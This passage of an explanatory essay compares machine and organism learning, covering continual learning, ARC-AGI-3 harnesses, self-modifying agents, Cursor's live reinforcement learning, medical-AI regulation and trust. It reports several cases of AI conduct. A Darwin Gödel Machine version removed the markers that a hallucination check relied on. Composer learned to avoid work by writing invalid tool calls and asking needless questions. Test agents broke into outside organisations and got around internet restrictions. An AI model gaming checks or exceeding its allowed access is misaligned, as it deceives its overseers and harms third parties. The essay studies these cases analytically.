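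Other researchers have tried to limit the damage by letting the model produce its own replay. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) had a frozen copy of a model write questions and answers on four familiar kinds of task, then mixed this material into the model's training on a new task, which was to judge what stance a text takes on a topic. Without replay, Qwen3-4B became on average 4.3 percentage points less accurate on four other tasks. With self-generated replay, it became 1.1 points more accurate on them and learned the new task equally well. None of those four tasks had been in the replay, so practising some tasks also preserved the model's accuracy on others.

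The largest model tested could also choose what to rehearse. When it was told what it would learn next and picked two of four kinds of task to rehearse, it kept 95.7% of its previously correct answers, compared with 92.9% when the two were picked at random. Two smaller models did no better than random choice. The choice was narrow because people had supplied the four options.

Replaying old examples also leaves less room for new ones. When Cho and colleagues held the total number of examples constant, replay reduced the gain on a medical task from 1.2 points to 0.5. The step size, which people also chose, had a much larger effect. In one series of runs, a model kept 97% of its correct answers with the smallest step size and 33% with a step size a hundred times larger.

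Average scores can hide such losses. In another run, 3.56% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Someone who had relied on an answer that became wrong would not have learned of the change from the average.

Ganguli (2026), in *TFGN*, reports that an addition to the network's architecture almost eliminates forgetting, without replay, in models of up to about nine billion parameters. The paper also gives an example of forgetting under ordinary training, in which a model trained on prose and then on program code was given an opening phrase about the history of artificial intelligence and continued it in Python.

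The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Ganguli withholds the mechanism, so other researchers cannot check it. The most impressive figure also comes from comparing a model that started with trained parameters to one that started with random parameters. When both started with random parameters, the method reduced forgetting about fourfold, which would still be useful if others could confirm it.

### Facts that stay in the input

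A model can use a new fact without changing its parameters. O'Neill and colleagues also put the sentence about each invented fact into the original model's input and asked the same kinds of question. Under their more lenient marking, the model got 91% right with the sentence and 4% without it. Even the model that had been through twenty rounds of training did much better when it had the relevant fact in its input. Its accuracy on questions that required it to apply a fact was 77%, compared with about 46% when it had to rely on its parameters.

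In-context learning is therefore quick and accurate, and it does not damage what the model already knows. But the model loses the benefit once the sentence is no longer in its input. The input also has a maximum length, so in a long task someone has to decide what to do with the older material.

Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is learning or only the activation of what the model already knows. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter argued that it is learning in the mathematical sense, then tested it on a large scale while accounting for what the models might have memorized. The models learned from examples, but their accuracy varied widely between tasks with a similar formal structure and fell when the test cases differed from the examples. He concluded that the models have only a limited ability to generalize in this way.

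If learning requires a lasting change, the answer also depends on what counts as the system. A conversation does not change the model itself, but it does change the larger system made up of the model and a stored record of the conversation. That system will respond differently next time if the model reads the record. A person with severe amnesia who keeps a diary is in a similar position. Most people would hesitate to say that he had learned what is in the diary, though he can act on it.

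Some systems make lasting changes for one problem at a time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition to solve abstract puzzles, describes the rise of "refinement loops", in which a system tries a solution to a single puzzle, receives feedback, revises the solution and tries again. Most revise a program, but some revise the parameters of a neural network, and networks with only seven million parameters and no pretraining have performed competitively. In such systems, training and use are hardly distinct, although people still design the loop and choose the feedback.

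### Unfamiliar games

Puzzles with worked examples leave out much of what infants do, because someone has already chosen the examples. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

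(human moves ÷ machine moves)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who were playing the game for the first time. If that person needs 10 moves and the machine needs 20, the machine scores 25%. Thinking is free, since only moves count.

People solved every ARC-AGI-3 game, while the best frontier model scored 0.37% at launch, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.50%. But an average person would not score 100%, because that score represents the performance of a very good player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

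The machines improved quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. Most of the difference between the two September results comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a game and determines what information the model receives at each move.

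The model starts each move with only what the harness gives it. In July, OpenAI noticed that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized older material. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move.

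OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point the same way. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the provider's own method of summarizing. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
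|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons, though the effect is not perfectly consistent. With the Provider Adapter, extra reasoning makes almost no difference. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the record each harness keeps between moves. Astra's parameters do not change, and what it learns about a game is in that record.

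One could object that the second harness contributes to the result, as some harnesses do. The Decoder's report on the launch describes a hand-built one with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on a game they didn't. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. Letting a model keep its own reasoning is a general setting. People would also do badly if they lost their train of thought after every move and had only their notes.

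The results are evidence against the common view that machines always need far more experience than people. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median player who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to continue to distinguish people from machines. However, Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of text, whereas the human players had only one lifetime's experience.

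They also make it less likely that in-context learning is only retrieving stored knowledge, because the model has to discover each game's rules by acting. It is unclear how new the games were to the models. The format was public before Anthropic finished Opus 5, and The Decoder's article on that model suggests the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Astra also appeared after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to it until someone tests it on games of an unfamiliar type.

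Even without that doubt, the learning is short-lived. The Standard harness keeps a model's notes for only one game, so the model can't use them in the next. The human testers typically tried about nine games in a session and could use what they had learned in earlier ones. A harness could keep the notes across games, but they would keep growing, and the model would have to either compress them or write parts of them into its parameters, with the risks that O'Neill and colleagues found.

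The games also test only part of what it means to have a goal. The model isn't told what counts as winning, so it must infer the goal, which the toy model y = wx could not do. But the goal it infers is one the game's designers had already set. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike the outside world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

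### Programs that alter themselves

To change how it learns, a learner needs access to more than its notes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an extreme case, a theoretical program called the Gödel machine. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved mathematically that the change will improve its expected success. In practice, nobody can prove in advance what most changes to a complicated program will do, so the Gödel machine has remained a design on paper.

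Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues replaced proof with testing in their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). It starts with a program that uses a language model to write code. The program edits its own source code, and the system tests each new version on a set of coding problems. The system also keeps weaker versions in an archive, since later versions built from them may be better. Its score on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers checked whether the program was inventing the results of its tools, one version passed by removing the markers that the check depended on.

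The archive resembles evolution's way of preparing for surprises, which machine learning usually lacks. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, contrast this with how engineers prepare for them. Engineers normally try to anticipate the problems, train one system on them and then release it. Evolution produces many different organisms, any part of which can change, and later events remove the ones that can't cope. Zebra mussels, for example, travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, though nothing in their history had specifically prepared them for those waters.

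The example of the mussels makes animals seem more adaptable than they are, because we hear much less about those that died in the tanks or soon after. As with new senses, it is the lineage that adapts, rather than any single animal. Lehman and colleagues also see no reason why machine learning couldn't use the same strategy. They describe a gap in current methods, and systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine have begun to fill a small part of it.

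Other systems change their parameters instead of their code. Self-adapting language models, or SEAL (2025), write their own training material from a passage they have read and can specify how to train on it. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied SEAL's method to 100 short passages in a row. At the end, the model correctly answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 28.2% for the original model, which had not read any of them. A rival team ran this test of SEAL, but the loss is similar in size to the one O'Neill and colleagues found with repeated statements.

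Wang and colleagues built a system called SCoL that also chooses where to store new material. Its language model is a stack of 28 layers. After reading a passage, the model names up to ten layers, and training then changes only those. The researchers first train the model to choose well, using a reward that rises when it learns the current passage and falls when it forgets earlier ones. Right after each passage, this model answered 35.4% of the questions correctly. At the end, it correctly answered 20.5% of the questions about earlier passages.

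That is a large improvement on SEAL, but still below the 28.2% the model scored without reading anything. Choosing which layers to change did little for retention, since always changing the last ten gave 20.1%. It helped more with the passage at hand, where the fixed rule reached only 28.8%. In a second experiment, the model worked through long documents in pieces, with a reward based on its own predictions and no questions until the end. It then answered 42.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.5% for the original model, although there were only forty documents.

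In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) set up six agents, each built around a language model that keeps no memory between sessions. An agent wakes at intervals and reads files about who it is, how it should act and what has happened to it. It can rewrite these files for the next time it wakes. Each use of the language model draws money from the agent's budget, and Masumori and colleagues treat running out of money as death.

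| Program | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any part of its code | The hardware, and the need to prove a first change useful by the original measure of success | Whoever wrote the first version |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its instructions, tools and way of working | The language model's parameters, the coding tests and the procedure for developing new versions | Zhang, Clune and colleagues; the makers of the language model |
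| SEAL | Its training material, some training settings and, through them, its parameters | The reward and the basic method of training | The researchers who built it |
| SCoL | Which layers each passage changes | The reward, the step size and the method of training | Wang and colleagues |
| OpenLife | Its memory, its files on identity and conduct, and how often it wakes | The language model's parameters and the budget | Masumori and colleagues; the makers of the language models |

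Each program has an outer part that it cannot alter, much as Beaulieu and Kriegman argued in general terms. This alone does not rule out agency, just as the fixed chemistry of a cell does not. More importantly, in the three such systems that people have run on tests, the fixed part includes the measure of success. The Darwin Gödel Machine can change how it works but not how its success is measured. The version that removed the markers got around a measure but did not adopt a new one.

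### Agents with a budget

OpenLife is different because it has no fixed score. A language model comments on how each of an agent's actions turned out, and the agent may revise its files in response. The agents have no assigned task except, in effect, to keep going. By mid-June 2026 they had run on the open internet for about twelve weeks, and the project was still under way.

The agents did learn from experience in the broad sense. One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact, and they warned one another about a fraudulent job marketplace. Another agent, sami, moved from posting in bulk, which hardly anyone answered, to writing essays. The language models behaved differently after reading the agents' updated notes, but their parameters stayed the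 same.

The agents were much less successful at supporting themselves. Each started with $600 and was supposed to earn the rest of what it needed. None earned enough to keep going, so on 9 May the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. In June a stranger bought sami's collection of essays for $5. Masumori and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the agents' limited abilities and partly to an internet that requires phone numbers and proof of being human. They observe that language models are good at solving problems they are given, but much weaker at finding the problems they would have to solve to support themselves.

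It is also hard to credit the agents with the aim of surviving. Masumori and colleagues started from software with instructions that described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and barred it from pursuing self-preservation. In late April they removed these instructions and described the agent as artificial life living in the real world. The share of messages that the agents sent without a prompt then rose steeply. The researchers also changed other things during the run, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new description. Any aim that appeared when the wording changed, and might disappear if it changed again, is a poor example of one that grew out of the agent's own activity.

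A critic could also question whether running out of money is anything like death. An agent's files would still exist, and a new payment would restart it, as recharging restarts a phone. OpenLife's agents do maintain part of what makes them distinctive, because they keep rewriting the files that each new session starts from. This is closer to self-maintenance than anything a phone does. But the agents do not build the language model, the servers or their supply of money, and people created their accounts and repaired their failures. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents produce themselves, only that such systems can now be studied.

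### Which contrasts have narrowed

The difference in who chooses the data has narrowed most. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, what a model observes depends on its own moves, and Astra explored more efficiently than most people. Engineers still chose its training text, but a child doesn't choose her native language or her school either, so the remaining difference is one of degree.

Current systems learn during a task and can keep notes for later ones, but they cannot yet repeatedly write what they learn into their parameters without serious losses. Replay and better training methods reduce these losses, which suggests a difficult engineering problem more than a permanent barrier. The published experiments with good controls used small models, so nobody can be sure from them how the largest models would do.

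Programs can now change some of their own ways of learning, by editing their tools, writing their training material or choosing which layers to update. There is little comparable evidence that they change their own aims. OpenLife comes closest to showing this, because its agents rewrite the files that describe what they care about, but the largest shift in their behaviour followed a change the researchers made.

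The contrast over who sets the goal therefore remains mostly intact. Models can infer an unstated goal, which makes them more capable, but the goals in these experiments still came from game designers, reward formulas and prompts. The contrast over existence has hardly weakened. OpenLife's agents had a reason to learn how to earn a living, but when they failed, the researchers covered their costs.

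## What happens when systems in use keep learning or stop

Most companies freeze a model's parameters when they release it and bring out a new version every few months. This avoids catastrophic forgetting and gives users the same version that the company tested, but the model becomes outdated as the world changes. A few companies keep adjusting the parameters according to what users do. One is Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models.

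| System | What changes while people use it | Who decides whether the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with fixed parameters | Only the text in its input | Nobody; the change ends with the conversation |
| A chatbot that keeps notes | The notes | The program, within limits that its developers set |
| Most medical AI software | Nothing, until the maker issues an update | The maker and, for many changes, a regulator |
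| Cursor's coding models | The parameters, every few hours | Cursor, after running its own tests |

### When the model stays fixed

Suppose training sets w in the model y = wx to 2, which is correct at the time. The correct value then rises by 0.1 a year. For x = 5, the model still outputs 10, which is 0.5 too low after one year and 1 too low after two. Because the error score squares the difference, it is four times as high after two years as after one. But nobody can calculate this score unless someone keeps collecting correct answers, and in many uses those arrive late or never.

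A model can also become misleading when the task stays the same. For example, software might flag 90% of cancerous skin lesions (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). In a clinic where 10 lesions in 100 are cancerous, it flags 9 cancers and 9 harmless lesions, so half of its alarms are right. If more people with harmless lesions come in and the share of cancers falls to 2 in 100, only about one alarm in six is right. The software's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but a doctor who still treats each alarm as an even chance of cancer will greatly overestimate the risk.

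*A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* reports a related problem in a real skin-cancer model. A model is well calibrated if, among the lesions to which it gives a 30% chance of cancer, about 30% are cancerous. This model's calibration drifted when the researchers applied it to a different group of patients, and a local correction with one adjustable number did not reliably repair it. The researchers compared groups of patients, not years, but a hospital's patients can also change over time.

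Cursor has measured a change in what people want from a model. It builds its benchmark from its own engineers' coding sessions and updates it as their work changes. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), tasks in the third version involve changing more than twice as many files and lines of code, on average, as tasks in earlier versions. Developers also hand over more long-running jobs, such as monitoring experiments. Cursor picks the tasks and wants the benchmark to stay difficult, so they aren't a neutral sample of programming. Still, a model trained for the older requests could suit less and less of the work even if it kept all its skills.

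A gradual loss of accuracy is easy to miss. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on overseeing medical AI, points out that the US regulator's database of adverse events cannot capture such a loss because it is not a reportable event.

### How Cursor turns users' reactions into training

Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and may display it as a suggestion. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keep typing. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company uses these choices for reinforcement learning (RL).

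Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for each accepted suggestion, −0.25 for each rejected one, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25% and negative when p is below 25%. Cursor's real reward follows the same principle but is more complicated. For instance, it also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

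Training then makes well-rewarded choices more likely. In the simplest version, a single parameter θ sets the probability of showing a suggestion at 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. Each time the model shows a suggestion, θ changes by the step size times the reward times the probability of not showing it. With a step size of 1 and θ at 0, an acceptance (reward 0.75) raises θ by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and a rejection (reward −0.25) lowers it by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. One acceptance cancels out three rejections, so θ has no overall tendency to move if programmers accept exactly one suggestion in four.

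The calculation is only valid for suggestions that came from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it, which took one and a half to two hours in 2025. If the model stopped making a certain kind of suggestion, Cursor would collect no reactions showing that programmers had started to want it.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they presumably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the improvement was mostly that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

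In March 2026, the company described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by editing files and running commands. Before release, Composer trains in simulated coding sessions. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person directing the work, so they also train on real sessions:

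1. The current version works for users, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from their sessions.
2. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's parameters according to those rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its benchmarks to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

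A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day. It compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved model, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest, and the company measured them itself. Comparing different users over the same period is a sound method, but Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or a margin of error. The figure for edits is also hard to interpret by itself, because a model could raise its share of surviving edits by attempting only safe ones. Something like this happened during training.

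### Rewards for avoiding the work

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure without doing what people wanted it to capture. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases, both caused by gaps in the reward.

Composer uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command, by writing a request in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid request, so those examples could not bring a negative reward. Composer then learned to write invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. Training does not affect invalid requests directly, so they become more likely by comparison. This process is enough to produce the behavior, though Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did it "deliberately". Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

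The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write could not count against it. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

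Tab's reward has the same structure, with 0 for doing nothing, and it works as intended there because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion and often doesn't need one. Composer's user has asked for a piece of work, so avoiding the work is a failure even if the reward doesn't reflect it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when they don't get what they want, so each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. Attempts work as bug reports only if users' dissatisfaction affects the reward. In the case of the clarifying questions it evidently didn't, or not strongly enough, since the behaviour kept spreading until employees looked at a chart. Live users make such failures easier to discover, but someone still has to check for them.

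Simulated training needs the same supervision. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or to use only the command line instead of its other tools. The staff watch for such habits and add rewards or penalties when they appear.

### Who is learning

Composer's parameters stay fixed between releases and change only with each new version. One could say that the model learns slowly, in five-hour steps, or that Cursor learns and stores what it has learned in a model.

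The model learns in the broad sense, because its own sessions with users lastingly change its parameters and it responds differently afterwards. This counts as learning even though someone else decides what to reward, since parents also decide what to praise. If Cursor closed, the latest version would still behave as its users had trained it to, much as a pupil still knows French after the school has shut.

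But the company still designs the rewards, runs the tests and decides whether an update takes effect. When Composer learned to ask questions instead of making edits, the company discovered that its reward was faulty, and only the company could act on that discovery. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's description of learning as outsourced to human experts fits this case quite well, even though the model's parameters change every few hours.

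The way Cursor replaces its models is stronger evidence for counting the company as a learner. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model made by another company, Moonshot, rather than by continuing from the parameters of Composer 1.5. Anything Composer 1.5 had learned from users could therefore reach Composer 2 only through the data, rewards and tests that Cursor carried over. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5 again for its next model, *Composer 2.5*.

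*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes families of models in which a general model is adapted into specialized ones, for coding or medicine, say, and those are adapted for particular products. A company that moves to a better general model often has to rebuild the specialized skills it had trained into the old one. If it stays with the old model to keep those skills, it also keeps that model's limits. People don't face this choice, because they keep the same brain for life.

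The model learns, but over several years the learner is the company together with whichever model it is using at the time. By the biologists' standard, the company is a better candidate than the model for having something at stake, because it has to earn money to continue, whereas Composer 1.5 lost nothing when Composer 2 replaced it. But few people would call a company a living thing, and the biologists' argument was about organisms.

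### Rules for software that changes

A test result applies to the version tested, under the conditions of the test. The conditions can change even if the model is fixed. A model that learns from its users can keep up with those changes, but it soon differs from the version that was tested. If a new version were released every five hours, a model would go through about 1,750 versions in a year. By the time a three-month outside review ended, the model would be more than 400 versions past the one reviewed.

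Medical regulators have dealt with this problem longer than most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized roughly 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. The maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could affect safety or effectiveness.

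In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to avoid repeated applications, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A maker may submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the agency authorizes both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. Under the current recommendations, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan should describe the changes, give the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their effects.

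In a webinar on an earlier version of the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials gave the example of software that highlights possible cancers in live images. Its plan for changes allows the maker to retrain it for speed, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed levels. If retraining makes it 20% faster with the same accuracy, the maker may release the new version and only has to document the change. To use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, the maker must apply again, because the plan does not mention doses.

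The officials also recommended comparing each changed version with the original device and considering the combined effect of all the changes. Otherwise, small losses can add up unnoticed when updates are frequent. If a maker compares each version only with the one before and ignores drops in sensitivity of up to half a percentage point, sensitivity could be five points lower after ten updates, even though the device passed every comparison.

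Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has changed under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do at least as well in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The maker changed a locked device once, in a controlled way, and the device did not learn while doctors were using it.

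Plans may also cover automatic updates, and the FDA suggests that makers limit how far these can go. But an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive, and *AEGIS* still describes devices on the market as generally locked. Even planned updates are rare. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Nearly all medical AI in the United States therefore stops learning when it goes on sale, partly by its makers' choice.

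The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. A substantially modified system counts as new and must be assessed again for compliance with the law. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes an exception for systems that continue to "learn" (the law's own quotation marks) after release. Changes in how they work do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give about these changes in advance, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow.

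The National Law Review reports that an EU amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Coding assistants are neither medical devices nor on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so Cursor doesn't need this kind of approval for the releases it makes every five hours.

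Both sets of rules allow learning only within limits written down beforehand. In its webinar the FDA defined AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". A system that changed its own aims could hardly qualify under either set, because its maker could not describe the change in advance. So the rules in effect require a medical device to be a learner whose goals come from someone else, which is what sceptics say every machine is. This seems sensible for a device that looks for cancer.

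Such a plan is harder to write for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper without legal force, and it is accepting comments until 19 October. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the current rules call for renewed testing when a maker changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any discrete change. The paper suggests repeating benchmarks at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the device's output. It also considers assessing such devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with tests of competence, supervised practice and the periodic re-evaluation that doctors undergo because they go on learning and forgetting after they qualify.

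### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In 2026, agents at two leading AI companies took actions that their developers had not authorized. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests run with faulty settings, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models.

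These events show a limit of freezing a model. Developers normally test a model with its parameters fixed, but it can still act in new ways when its input changes, for instance when other agents send it messages. A test of one agent working alone would not have shown how it responds to those messages. The events happened in testing and training, so they are not evidence about models that learn from their users.

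Training may have given these agents goals that nobody set, since nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face and their developers plainly didn't want it. Or the agents may have taken their objective of doing well in the test too literally. METR judged that they attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, which fits the second explanation better. The faulty settings at Anthropic also suggest that part of the problem there was how people had arranged the tests.

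The two explanations are more similar than they seem, because "the objective" can mean what the developers wanted, what they wrote in the instructions or what training had rewarded. An agent that studies the scoring program is pursuing a high score, even though people wanted an honest measure of its skill. In this respect it resembles the robot that sat on the doormat to get its reward.

Composer's case is clearer because Cursor could identify the gap in Composer's reward. The behaviour stabilized once the company closed that gap, as one would expect from literal pursuit of an objective. Repeating the test on OpenAI's agents without scoring would help show whether they too were pursuing their objective literally or had a goal that nobody set. If they still broke out, such a goal would be much more plausible. Without that comparison, literal pursuit is the better guess, because it explains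 the agents' interest in the scoring program without assuming any further goal.

The difference affects what developers should do next. If the agents were too literal, better rewards and clearer limits should remove much of the problem, though Cursor's experience suggests that people will find the gaps one at a time, after a model has exploited them. If training can produce lasting aims that no reward or instruction describes, correcting the reward may leave those aims in place, and developers would also need ways to detect them inside the model.

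## What trust requires, and whether a trained system can meet it

Closing the gaps in a reward makes a model more reliable. Several philosophers hold that no amount of reliability would make it something people could trust, because trust involves more than expecting good performance.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares two men who each rely on somebody. Stan, a thief, has noticed that a homeowner is out every Monday from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., and he plans to burgle her house then. Brendan has a chronic illness, and when his pain gets worse he goes to the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Stan's prediction may well be the more accurate, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on, since the homeowner wouldn't be letting Stan down if she stayed in bed with a cold.

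Philosophers mostly agree that trust includes reliance but disagree about what else it includes. They usually start from trust between people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls arguably the dominant paradigm. The sceptics' claim is about this kind of trust, so it is the relevant kind here, even if it may seem unfair to machines. If people could trust a machine only in the way that Stan counts on the homeowner, the sceptics would be right.

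### Four accounts of trust

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) sorts the leading accounts of trust into four kinds, according to what they require beyond reliance. These further requirements all concern what the trusted party is like, not how it learned, so learning can matter only indirectly, by producing the required quality or by giving evidence of it.

Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper opened much of the present debate, held that trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards us, and not just on their habits or fears. The people of Königsberg supposedly relied on Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same time every day, but they were relying only on his habit. A child learns to be kind partly because adults praise her for it, and the kindness is still hers, so training need not rule out goodwill. But reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a reason for caution,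 because it rewards a language model for pleasing its raters, and an answer can please someone without being good for them. We could not tell from the ratings alone whether the training had produced something like goodwill or something more like flattery.

Richard Holton holds that trusting people involves being ready to feel betrayed if they fail us and grateful if they don't. Giubilini, writing on an Oxford blog about practical ethics, retells Holton's example of a rock climber who can reach the top with a rope or by taking a companion's hand. Even if the two are equally reliable, the climber would feel betrayed only by a companion who didn't bother to pull. Feeling betrayed by the rope would be a mistake, because a rope can't answer for what it does. Learning matters here because people become answerable largely by learning what others expect of them and how their actions affect others.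 A baby can't betray anyone because it hasn't yet learned these things. Holton's account leaves open whether training could teach them to a machine in the relevant sense.

Katherine Hawley argued that trust depends on commitment rather than goodwill. In her example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, you regularly bring too much lunch to work. A colleague might count on the leftovers but couldn't fairly complain if you finished everything one day, because you never committed to sharing. If you had promised to share, your colleague could have trusted you to bring the food, whether or not you liked each other.

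Memory matters on this account because a commitment has to last until it falls due. A chatbot that keeps no notes may agree to remind a user to take her medicine tomorrow, but it will have no record of the agreement when the time comes. One that keeps notes could give the reminder. It is less clear whether the chatbot itself has made a commitment, since a passenger who is promised a refund by an airline's chatbot will expect the airline to pay.

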